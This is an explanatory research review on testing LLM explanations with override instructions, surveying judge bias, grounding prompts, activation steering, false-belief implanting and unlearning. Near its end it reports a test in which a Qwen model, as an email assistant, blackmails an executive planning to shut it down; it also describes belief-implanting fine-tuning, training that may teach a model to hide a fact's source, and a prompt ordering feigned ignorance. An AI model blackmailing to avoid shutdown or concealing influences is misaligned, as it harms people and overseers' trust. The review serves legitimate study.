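Half of the candidates match the swapped reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%, which is about what GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B scored after random swaps. A judge that graded entirely by its own knowledge would score close to zero, because it would reject the candidates that match the reference and accept the ones that contradict it. Llama scored 36%, which suggests that it graded partly by its own knowledge. Overall, the most common mistake was rejecting a candidate that matched the reference.

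The judges understood the task, since their accuracy was almost the same with a wrong reference they believed as with the original reference. They had more trouble with well-established facts than with facts that change quickly, which fits the earlier evidence that widely known facts are harder to suppress.

After random swaps on the science questions, more forceful instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy only from 49 to 34 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points, although reasoning usually helped when the swap was plausible. GPT-5 lost at most 3 points on any of the four datasets, so switching to a stronger judge works better than making the instructions more forceful.

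Judging quality is harder than matching an answer. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive a text was, using four prompts, one of which told them to judge only the rhetoric and disregard whether they agreed. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" 6 out of 7. Human raters gave both a 1, since each is a single sentence with no argument. All 15 models favoured the claims they had learned to believe, by up to 3.4 points on average. None of the prompts removed the bias on harmful claims or misinformation, and telling the models to set their own views aside often made it worse.

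Zahraei and colleagues used a person who doesn't exist, Soriel Anvik, to address the possible objection that the judges were behaving sensibly because truth is part of what makes a claim persuasive. They trained one copy of a small open model, OLMo-3 7B, on about 1,000 documents that praised him and another copy on about 800 that criticised him. The first copy's rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the second copy's rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. Average changes were smaller, mostly between 1 and 2 points.

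An invented twin shows how a model rates something it knows nothing about. The Anvik experiment does the reverse, showing what happens when a model acquires beliefs about something it didn't know before. This is good evidence that beliefs cause the difference in ratings, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the trained model may still be treating whatever it believes as persuasive.

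Zahraei and colleagues examined cases where a judge gave a bare assertion at least 5 out of 7, and found that 88% of the explanations acknowledged the lack of evidence. One judge gave 6 out of 7 to a sentence that it called a "generally accepted truth", while noting that the sentence offered no support. That judge disobeyed the instruction, but its explanation seems to give the real reason for the score. In most of the remaining 12%, the explanation cited studies or expert opinion that the text didn't contain. So a scorer should record disobeying an override instruction and giving an unfaithful explanation as separate failures.

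### Which way each bias would mislead a test

Leakage usually makes an answer change too little. The effect on the test depends on whether the explanation cites the knowledge that leaked.

Suppose a model rates psyllium husk 6 "because it helps digestion". When told that it has never heard of the item, it lowers the rating to 5, but it rates the invented twin 4. An experimenter who looks only at the drop from 6 to 5 would conclude that the knowledge raised the rating by one point, when it probably raised it by two. This leakage makes a faithful explanation look less faithful than it is. Comparing the original rating with the twin's would correct this.

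But a twin's name is also unfamiliar, which can mislead the experimenter in the other direction. If the instruction forbids only the use of health benefits, a model may obey it and still rate psyllium husk above the twin because the name sounds real. The experimenter might then conclude that the instruction failed, or attribute the whole two-point difference to the health benefits. The explanation would look more complete than it is, because it omits the name's familiarity.

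Belief bias tends to make the model's explanation look correct. Suppose a model accepts an argument with a true conclusion and explains that "the conclusion follows from the premises", which implies that its beliefs played no part. If the experimenter tells it to ignore whether the conclusion is true and it accepts the argument again, the explanation seems to pass the test, but the model could have relied on its belief both times. A better test keeps the argument's form and replaces the nouns with nonsense words or with words that make the conclusion false. The same applies to a judge who claims to have assessed only the rhetoric.

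A biased judge can distort the results even if the model under test behaves perfectly. For example, a judge that treats tomatoes as fruits may mark "no" as wrong when it is correct under the dessert definition. As a judge, GPT-4o was 77% accurate on the science questions after plausible swaps. If all its errors were rejections of matching answers, it rejected about 46% of those answers, and a model that followed the definition 90% of the time would appear to follow it only 49% of the time. With GPT-5 as the judge, the figure would be about 87%. A judge that rates explanations could add an error in the opposite direction by favouring "It develops from the flower and holds seeds", which is true, over a reply that correctly applies the dessert definition. An experimenter can avoid the first problem by checking yes/no answers with a simple rule instead of a judge.

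## Does the instruction change more than its target?

Leakage can leave an answer unchanged even though it depended on the forbidden fact. An override instruction can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to that fact, by blocking other knowledge or turning the question into a different task. An experimenter who treats every changed answer as support for the original explanation will then give that explanation undeserved credit.

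### Ruling out all background knowledge

The broadest override instruction tells a model to use only what the prompt supplies. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested such an instruction on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 125 factual questions. The prompts normally included facts from a knowledge graph, a database of short statements such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". In one condition, the words "No facts are available" replaced these facts.

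Canedo scored the answers by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the words in the reply that belong to the right answer) and recall $R$ (the share of the right answer's words that appear in the reply):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the right answer is "South Korea" and the model replies "Korea", the precision is 1, the recall is 0.5 and the F1 is 0.67.

With no facts supplied, models scored 0.035 when told to answer "using only the provided facts" and 0.299 when a plain prompt asked them to answer to the best of their knowledge. The models therefore knew a fair number of the answers but gave almost none of them under the restriction. Canedo also calls the plain prompt the permissive prompt, but the template of that name invited models to combine supplied facts with their own knowledge, and Canedo never ran it without facts.

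This obedience is impressive, but such a broad instruction is no use for testing an explanation. A model that answers the tomato question using only the information in the question can't use the botanical definition or anything else it knows about tomatoes. If it stops answering "yes", this shows only that the "yes" depended on something in its background knowledge.

### How different wording creates a false effect

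Canedo originally compared runs with facts under the strict prompt to runs without facts under the plain one. On questions involving four database relations, supplying correct facts appeared to lower F1 from 0.545 to 0.208, and Canedo took this as evidence that facts written out as text interfere with reasoning.

The comparison had changed two things at once. With the strict prompt and no facts, the score on these questions was 0.061, which makes it possible to separate them:

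$$\underbrace{0.208 - 0.545}_{\text{apparent effect}} = \underbrace{(0.208 - 0.061)}_{\text{adding facts}} - \underbrace{(0.545 - 0.061)}_{\text{restricting the model}}$$

Adding the facts raised the score by 0.147, while the restriction lowered it by 0.484. Canedo retracted the finding. With the strict prompt in both conditions, the facts clearly helped on questions with one, two or three relations. The 0.147 gain, on questions with four relations, is not statistically significant because there were only 12 such questions.

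An override test can easily repeat this mistake. The original prompt contains only the question "Is a tomato a fruit?", while the second adds a prohibition and perhaps a new format for the reply. Any difference between the answers then looks like an effect of removing botanical knowledge, though the other changes may have caused it.

The format alone can reverse a result. Canedo tried to measure how much the restriction hurt performance when correct facts were available. The strict prompt required a line beginning with "Answer:", while the permissive one allowed free text. The restriction seemed to lower F1 by 0.045 when the scoring program could fall back on reading free text, and to raise it by 0.039 when the program could not. Both results were statistically significant and came from the same replies. In another experiment, asking for the evidence before the answer, rather than after,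 lowered F1 by 0.021. An override test should therefore ask for the answer and the reason in the same order and format every time.

### Changing one fact and keeping the rest

A good test of an explanation changes only the knowledge that the explanation cites. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure for counterfactual reasoning, which is to infer the circumstances behind what happened, change one mechanism, and predict the consequences while holding those circumstances fixed. For example, if a robot grasps an object from a different direction, the object's movement should change but its weight should not.

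In the tomato example, the model has to stop using the botanical definition but still know that tomatoes have seeds, grow on vines and go into salads. If its "yes" came from a vague association between fruit and seeds, and the instruction also made it disregard the seeds, the "yes" would disappear and we would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on the definition.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested whether models can make such a selective change. One of its examples is "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

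The main experiment used yes/no questions about causes, so guessing would be right half the time. Each prompt asked the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked about a possible cause and effect. The accuracies below are approximate and are for GPT-4o and GPT-5 before any extra training.

| Role of the assumption | Example of an assumption | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
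| Repeats what the model knows | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
| Has no bearing on the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

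Yamin and colleagues describe two ways a model can fail. It can ignore the prompt's assumption and rely on what it learned in training, or it can follow the prompt when it needed to use what it had learned. GPT-4o and GPT-5 mostly failed in the first way. They handled irrelevant assumptions well but did no better than chance when an assumption contradicted what they had learned.

The result for contradictions is less damning than it looks, because some of the questions are debatable. Even if rain expands deserts, too much water still kills a cactus, so "no" is a defensible answer to the cactus question. The prompts also used the words "assume that" and didn't include an instruction to ignore anything. Still, replacing a fact creates the same ambiguity about its consequences. An experimenter can avoid most of it by choosing a question with one clear chain of facts, as in the Paris example.

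Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples, helped only partly. After training on 160 examples with worked reasoning, GPT-4o reached about 90% accuracy on assumptions that added something new and improved on irrelevant ones, but it gained little on contradictions. Fine-tuning the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on irrelevant assumptions.

To see why, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial world of entities and relations, then fine-tuned them on altered facts. The models quickly learned to repeat whichever entity the altered fact mentioned. This shortcut gives the right answer to the Eiffel Tower question, since "Italy" is in the prompt. But if the altered fact instead puts New York in Canada, the shortcut gives the wrong answer, "Canada", to the same question. The models never did well on such irrelevant changes,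 although these made up a third of the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers mixed altered facts into the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% on every type of question.

A model with this shortcut would pass a poorly designed override test. If it answers "no" whenever the prompt defines something as a dessert, it will give the expected answer about the tomato without applying the new definition of fruit.

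### The same passage can help or harm

How far a model should follow the prompt depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) held the facts constant and varied only the task. They first found out what each model believed, such as that boulders carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly (Mars's gravity made the grooves), or contradicted it absurdly (aliens made them at a dance party). A fourth version added an explanation to the plausible contradiction. GPT-4o wrote this explanation, so it was not the tested model's own reasoning.

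The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. The copying task is scored by F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the others by the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Absurd contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 78 | 80 | 83 | 81 |
| Answer only from the passage | 87 | 70 | 86 | 42 |
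| Answer only from the model's own knowledge | 77 | 26 | 4 | 48 |

The contradictions made almost no difference to copying, which requires no background knowledge. The explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 86% when the model had to follow the passage, but nearly eliminated correct answers when the model had to rely on its own knowledge. Sun and colleagues also tried repeating the plausible passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation. This also helped models follow the passage, and it interfered less with their use of what they knew.

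GPT-5.2 had similar trouble. Told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, it was right 89% of the time when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 72% when the passage was absurd and only 34% when it was a plausible contradiction. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini did much better in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, rarely adopting a false statement when told to rely on their own knowledge. The questions may explain some of the difference, because Sun and colleagues took theirs from collections in which each question has more than one acceptable answer. A model could reasonably change its answer after reading good evidence for another.

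An override test requires the model to follow the prompt on one point and its own knowledge on the rest, so it is safer to state the replacement definition without arguing for it. An argument ("cooks classify plants by taste, so...") may make the model more likely to adopt the definition, but it may also make it less likely to use facts it still needs. The argument also gives the model a reason to repeat, which makes its new explanation less informative.

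Forceful wording can have side effects. When Sun and colleagues changed "based only on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use", OLMo2-7B's average score fell from 44.5 to 30.8, while Mistral-7B's rose from 46.5 to 49.5. An experimenter who strengthens an instruction to reduce leakage should therefore strengthen the control's wording too.

### Refusing and playing a part

Sometimes the model stops doing the original task. The most obvious case is refusal, as when GPT-4 declined to label sentence pairs under contradictory definitions.

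*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the instruction's effect can spread beyond its target. The researchers told models to behave as if they had forgotten a famous person, then asked about that person and about closely related facts. A model told to forget Stephen King should no longer say who wrote *The Shining*, but should still say who plays Jack Torrance in the film. They scored each reply from 0 to 100 by the share of the right answer's wording it contained.

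In Llama-3-8B, the instruction cut the score on the forbidden person from 79.6 to 12.8, but it also cut the score on related facts from 90.7 to 55.7. The examples suggest that the model usually refused to answer. If the instruction's broad effect lowered both scores by the same 35 points, only about half of the 67-point fall was specific to the person. In Phi-3, a smaller model, the score on the person fell by only about 16 points and the score on related facts by about 4.

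Refusing is also different from forgetting. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images of people. A prompt-only method scored 100 on strict refusal but between 38 and 74 on five other checks.

Other instructions explicitly ask the model to pretend. *Cortex* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a small Qwen model it has "zero knowledge" of ten people, again including Stephen King. The prompt orders the model to "feign complete ignorance", to hide the restriction from the user, and to leave these people out of answers to broader questions. The model has to recognise that King belongs on a list of horror writers in order to omit him. It is also forbidden to mention the real reason for the omission, so its explanation of the list can't be faithful. For this reason, an override test should never ask a model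 to hide the instruction.

The task can also change less visibly. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave models an impossible job: a program rejected every submission. The model had to rate its strain from 1 to 7 with each action. One tool was described as relieving "processing strain" but did nothing to the task. Claude Opus 4.5's rating fell by an average of 1.48 points after it used this tool, whereas a neutral tool made no difference.

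Szeider then told the models that the language about strain was cosmetic and that their ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding. Opus never used the tool in ten runs with this instruction, compared with 32 uses without it. Its average rating rose from 3.01 to 3.53, close to the 3.65 of the runs with the neutral tool. These averages don't show whether Opus had learned to disregard the language when it rated its strain, because it avoided the tool and there were no ratings after its use to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 kept using the tool, and their ratings still fell afterwards.

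### Controls for the tomato question

Each of these side effects can make a model stop calling the tomato a fruit, so that the botanical explanation looks faithful when it isn't. Researchers need different controls to detect them.

| Side effect | Misleading reply | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model disregards everything it knows | "The question doesn't give enough information." | Ask "Do tomatoes contain seeds?" under the same instruction. The answer should still be "yes". |
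| The model plays someone ignorant | "No. I've only ever seen it in salads." | Ask several easy questions about plants that don't depend on the definition. |
| The wording or format changes the answer | "No." | Use an irrelevant override with the same wording and format, such as one about the geological definition of rock. |
| The model copies from a replacement definition | "No. It isn't a dessert." | Attach the definition to another word: "Here, 'nut' means a sweet plant food eaten as dessert." The tomato should still be a fruit. |

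Asking whether tomatoes have seeds is useful because a model needs that fact to apply the botanical definition, but the fact is not itself the definition. If the model now denies it, the instruction has removed too much. The redefinition of "nut" keeps nearly all the replacement's wording but changes the word being redefined, so it can show whether a model is reacting to the mention of dessert.

Refusals also make the results harder to count. Suppose a model always answers "yes" without the instruction, and 100 runs with it produce 40 answers of "yes", 20 of "no" and 40 refusals. Counting the refusals as changes gives a change rate of 60%, while leaving them out gives 33%. Neither figure is right in general, since the model might have answered either "yes" or "no" in the runs where it refused. If refusals are this common, rewording the instruction is better than choosing between the two rates.

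The controls can also be combined into one estimate. Let $T$ be the share of runs in which the model calls the tomato a fruit, and $U$ the share of correct answers to questions that the definition shouldn't affect. The experimenter measures both under the real override and under an irrelevant one with matched wording:

$$\text{specific effect} = (T_{\text{irrelevant}} - T_{\text{real}}) - (U_{\text{irrelevant}} - U_{\text{real}})$$

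Suppose $T$ is 90% under the irrelevant override and 40% under the real one, while $U$ falls from 96% to 76%. General disruption then accounts for about 20 of the 50 points that $T$ lost, and the ban on the definition may explain the other 30. If $U$ had also fallen by 50 points, the test would have provided no evidence for the explanation.

This subtraction assumes that side effects are equally strong for both kinds of question. So the unaffected questions should also be about tomatoes or similar plants, and their right answer should usually be "yes". If it were usually "no", an instruction that simply pushed the model towards "no" would leave $U$ high, and the whole push would count as an effect of removing the definition.

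## Is the knowledge still active inside the model, and do changes to the weights remove it better?

An override instruction doesn't change a model's weights, so the forbidden fact is still stored there. It is harder to tell whether that fact affects the model while it answers, since the answer may look the same either way. Researchers who have the weights can track the model's internal activity as it follows the instruction. They can also change the weights to try to remove the fact, instead of telling the model to ignore it.

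### A switch between prompt and memory

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave open models passages containing a false claim, such as "The capital of France is London", and then asked about it. The correct answer was "Paris" when they told the model to ignore the passage and "London" when they told it to consider only the passage. The second instruction is a broad override instruction.

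They scored the models by pair accuracy, which gives credit only when a model answers correctly under both instructions:

$$\mathrm{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(q,c) \in S} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{a}_{\text{passage}}(q,c) = a_{\text{passage}}\big] \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{a}_{\text{memory}}(q,c) = a_{\text{memory}}\big]$$

Here $S$ is a set of questions $q$ with passages $c$, each $\hat{a}$ is the model's answer under one of the instructions, and each $a$ is the right answer under that instruction. A model that always repeats the passage gets half of its answers right but has a pair accuracy of zero. A model like DeepSeek V3, which usually followed a false document whatever the instruction, would therefore score low.

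After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B reached 85% to 95% accuracy. Llama without fine-tuning reached about 88% when the prompt included ten worked examples, but did much worse with the instruction alone. Accuracy also fell when a model had to reason from the false claim instead of copying it. In one set of problems, the passage might state that 5 = 9 and the question might ask for (5 + 1)/2. The answer is 5 according to the passage and 3 otherwise. Similarly, a model given a replacement definition has to apply it, not just repeat it.

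To find where the instruction takes effect, Minder and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction. Then they repeated the run that told the model to follow the passage, but overwrote part of its internal activity with activity from the run that told it to ignore the passage. If the answer changes from "London" to "Paris", the copied activity must carry the effect of the instruction. In the fine-tuned Llama, which has 32 layers, copying the output of the attention components in layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the answer in either direction. (Attention components bring in information from earlier words.)

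The effect turned out to be simpler still. The state of a model after each layer is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Minder and colleagues searched layer 16 for a single direction in that space that would control which source the model used. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the model's position along that direction by hand:

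$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^\top h)\,u + k\,u$$

Here $h$ is the state after layer 16, $u$ is the direction (with length 1), and $u^\top h$ is the current position of $h$ along $u$. The formula replaces that position with $k$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. Setting $k$ to 6 made the model follow the passage, and setting it to −6 made the model answer from memory.

With this one number set and no instruction, the fine-tuned Llama had a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when given the instruction. The same direction gave 73% in the ordinary chat version, which had not been trained on the task. This was significantly higher than with the instruction in the prompt. The switch therefore seems to exist before fine-tuning, and when a model doesn't follow the instruction, the instruction may simply have failed to set the switch. Across versions of Llama, pair accuracy correlated strongly (0.91)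 with how far apart the two instructions moved the model along this direction.

### Is the losing answer still computed?

In their search, Minder and colleagues assume that a model doing this task has to retrieve the remembered answer, retrieve the passage's answer, and choose between them. Their experiments don't establish this. If it is true, a model that replies "London" has also retrieved "Paris" and rejected it.

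Some of their results fit a different order of events, in which the model chooses a source first and then retrieves only the answer it needs. In Llama, the choice of source was mostly settled by layer 16, while the passage's answer became probable only after layer 24. The researchers suggest something similar about the later layers. They also changed the model's activity only at the last position in the prompt. Other research suggests that models retrieve facts at earlier words and pass them along, so a rejected "Paris" could be present at an earlier position they didn't test.

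Patching the activity in a few middle layers was enough to bring back "Paris" in a run where the prompt ruled out using memory. The instruction had changed the model's answer without removing the knowledge. If an instruction about the botanical definition works similarly, small differences in wording could be enough to make the model use the definition again.

There is more direct evidence that models keep using what they know while reading a prompt that contradicts it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-8B a system prompt with a single false fact, tagged as a fact. They read its internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which translates the state of a middle layer into the words it points towards, and counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "wrong". Just after the model read the fact,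 the average count was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones.

To tell these apart, the model must have compared the sentence with something it had learned, so at least part of its background knowledge was active before it wrote anything. But the prompt didn't tell the model to ignore its own knowledge, and that instruction might have reduced the signal. The lens also detects only that something seems wrong, not which fact the model is using.

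In Wang's experiment with redefined words, a word's familiar meaning weakened a model's preference for the new one even when the model answered correctly, which also suggests that the old knowledge stays active. To test an override instruction more directly, an experimenter could measure how strongly each layer represents the forbidden answer, with and without the instruction. An invented subject that the model knows nothing about would provide the baseline.

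### Attention heads that carry both

If a model kept its memories and the contents of the prompt in separate components, an experimenter could switch off memory and leave the rest alone. Early work suggested a separation like this. Each layer's attention component consists of several attention heads, and *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) described "memory heads" that promote the remembered answer and "context heads" that promote the one in the prompt. Removing heads of one kind made models rely more on the other source.

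Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the division between memory heads and context heads does not hold when the prompt changes. They identified the four most influential memory heads in Gemma-2b, a small model, using prompts that contradicted a fact in one sentence. When a coherent paragraph supported the false answer instead, two of the four acted as context heads. Switching off one of these two raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 with the one-sentence prompts but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also concludes that intervening on a single head may not steer a model reliably.

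Switching off several attention heads at once creates another difficulty, because each change alters the input to later heads. With a persuasive paragraph in the prompt, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

Li, Chen and Tong's method uses only attention heads whose effects are in the same direction across different kinds of conflict. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of those outputs. The table compares the method with written instructions and gives the range of average accuracy across three models.

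| Goal | No intervention | Instruction in the prompt | Adjusting heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory despite a persuasive false paragraph | 0.2–0.4% | 4–20% | 73–85% |
| Answer from the prompt despite memory | 35–45% | 40–47% | 66–67% |

The comparison is unfair to instructions because all the models were base models, which aren't trained to follow them. It does show that an intervention can recover knowledge that a prompt has almost completely displaced. After the false paragraph, the models hardly ever gave the remembered answer, but it was still available most of the time.

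The single direction in layer 16 is consistent with the finding about heads, because a layer's state adds up the output of many heads and can have a clear overall setting even though each head's role varies. But both interventions control how much a model relies on memory in general, whereas an override test targets one fact. Making the model rely more on the prompt would suppress the botanical definition along with the knowledge that tomatoes have seeds, just as an instruction to use only the supplied facts does.

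### Making a model believe something else

Researchers can also try to change a particular belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of implanting a false fact in Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Targeted weight edits.** AlphaEdit, a method of the same family as MEMIT, overwrites the link between a subject and what the model associates with it.
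- **Synthetic documents.** The researchers fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The 24 false facts tested ranged from plausible recent news to claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. A milder example was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

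The first of their three criteria was generality, or whether the model uses the fact when nobody asks about it. For example, a model that believes the oven should be set to 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven and allow for the extra heat when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well here, except on the most implausible facts. AlphaEdit did badly, often changing one statement without changing what follows from it.

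To test robustness, the second criterion, the researchers told the model that someone had trained it on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, again except for the most implausible facts. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, also did little to help the trained Qwen3-32B find the error, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

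For the third criterion, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. A standard probe mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false, whether prompting or documents had implanted them. The researchers then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. These detected most of the implanted facts, but when documents had implanted the facts, they missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues note that a probe may detect a quirk of the training texts, so detecting an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it.

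The researchers conclude that prompting doesn't implant beliefs deeply. But their measure of robustness is only partly relevant to an override test. One of the challenges told the model to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". A model that had been going along with a prompt should return to its own view when told to, so dropping the fact is a kind of obedience. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to pretend that the fact was true. It did so when they questioned it normally and stopped when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

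An experimenter who tests an explanation doesn't argue with the model afterwards, so resistance to argument matters less than whether the model applies the new fact wherever it is relevant. The prompts did fairly well at that. But the ease of recovering the old fact suggests that it remains available throughout, which makes leakage possible.

Synthetic documents may not be much better at displacing the kind of knowledge that explanations often cite. Llama's belief in a false fact after training was weaker when it had assigned that fact a lower probability beforehand. The botanical definition of fruit is familiar and supported by many other facts, so a definition that contradicts it would be among the harder false facts to implant.

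### A prompt that works better after training

Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the strength of fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 500 documents for each of roughly 1,000 mostly false facts, and put a tag stating the fact before each document. They wanted the model to treat whatever the tag stated as true, including facts it had never seen in training. This takes one training run, whereas the usual method needs a new run for every fact.

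The researchers asked the model whether a false fact in its prompt was accurate, then contradicted the model twice. Without this training, the model still asserted the fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, or about 2 in 320. After training, it did so in 47%, and a further stage of reinforcement learning raised this to 55%.

The 0.6% figure comes from a strict test of prompting. It counts only conversations in which the model asserted the fact from the start, and the opening question invited the model to judge the fact's accuracy. Much of the failure may therefore come from models that recognised the falsehood immediately rather than accepting it and later abandoning it. The prompt was also much weaker than the persuasive ones that Slocum and colleagues selected, since it only stated the fact in a tag.

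On simpler questions, the score rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. These scores exclude every reply that cites the prompt as the source of the fact. The original model nearly always cited the prompt when it went along with a false fact, so it also scored close to zero on the harder tasks. Excluding these replies is sensible for studying belief, but an override test has no reason to penalise a model for writing "According to the definition you gave, no", because that reply is correct and open about what influenced it.

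The lens readings give a better idea of what training changed. They come from the moment the model has finished reading the tag.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Words for "false" among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on documents about one false fact | Another false fact | 0.324 |
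| Trained to believe tagged facts | New false fact | 0.013 |

By this measure, the specially trained model represented a new falsehood almost as it would a truth. But the measure doesn't track belief closely. Before reinforcement learning, a fact's score had almost no correlation with how often the model defended it (0.03). Afterwards, the model tended to defend facts less often if they still registered as false (a correlation of −0.37).

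The reinforcement learning could also produce surface compliance. It rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag in its reasoning or reply, and Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this could teach a model to hide the source without believing the fact any more than before. Training on thousands of facts made the larger Qwen3.6-27B act on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but it acted on the fact without mentioning the source at most 20% of the time.

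The study confirms the earlier finding that ordinary models treat a false statement in the prompt as false even when they go along with it. But it also shows that suitable training can make a model accept new facts from a prompt much more deeply, so the weakness isn't inherent in prompts. A model trained this way still resists challenges less well than one trained on the particular fact. The experiments used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the researchers expect stronger models to be harder to persuade.

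That training is little help to someone testing the explanations of an existing commercial model, because they would have to change the model before using the prompt. Like the methods that Slocum and colleagues compared, it also replaces what the model knows with a false fact. None of these experiments tested whether a model can stop using a fact without being given a replacement.

### Unlearning one step of the reasoning

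The unlearning method of Tutek and colleagues is the closest counterpart to suppression at the level of the weights. A model answers a question with a chain of thought. The researchers then pick one step, train the model to make that step less probable, and ask the question again. If the answer changes, they take this as evidence that the model relied on the information in that step. They found that unlearning a key step often changed the answer, and that the models' new chains of thought supported different answers too.

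Suppose the step is "A tomato develops from the flower and holds seeds." An override test would tell the model not to use this reason, whereas Tutek and colleagues would weaken it in the weights and leave the question unchanged. The model would have no instruction to misread, overapply or treat as a hint, and no forbidden definition in the prompt to help it work out which answer to avoid. Most side effects of override instructions come from the extra sentence, so unlearning avoids them.

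Changing the weights doesn't solve the other problems with the test. If the model also stores the fact that tomatoes are fruits, it can still answer "yes" after the reason is removed. Because the removal is often partial, an unchanged answer can provide as little evidence about the original explanation as it does after a weak instruction.

It is also unclear what the model has unlearned, because training that makes one sentence less probable may weaken the wording more than the knowledge behind it. The model could still hold the same definition in other words. An experimenter could check by asking whether maple seed cases or cucumbers are fruits, which requires the definition but not the sentence about tomatoes. If the answers are still botanically correct, the model has kept the definition.

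### What it costs to change the weights

The most obvious drawback of unlearning and targeted edits is that they require access to the weights. Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, which Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts in GPT-4.1. The service didn't accept plain documents, so they trained the model on invented conversations instead, and this implanted the beliefs well. But an outsider who fine-tunes a model this way can't read its internal activity to check the result.

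Training a model on each new fact also takes more time and money than writing a one-sentence override instruction. Slocum and colleagues generated about 20 million tokens of documents per fact, which cost around $80. At that price, testing 100 explanations would cost $8,000 before any training.

Fine-tuning can also damage other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the mineral "orrenite". The original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8% of being real. In copies fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact, this rose to 34%. Scores on three standard tests of ability barely changed, so an experimenter relying on them would have missed the damage. In the copy trained on many tagged facts, the average rose only to 12%.

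Training a fact into a model can also make the model mention it where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and the model brought up the drug when someone asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each invented document with a special marker made this much rarer. But if training makes a model more likely to bring up a fact, the model may cite that fact in an explanation even when it had no effect on the answer, and the experimenter would then have changed what the test is supposed to measure.

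Training can change behaviour unrelated to the fact. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The original Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed him in 121 of 240 runs. The version trained to believe tagged facts did so in 33 of 240, although the training wasn't meant to affect blackmail.

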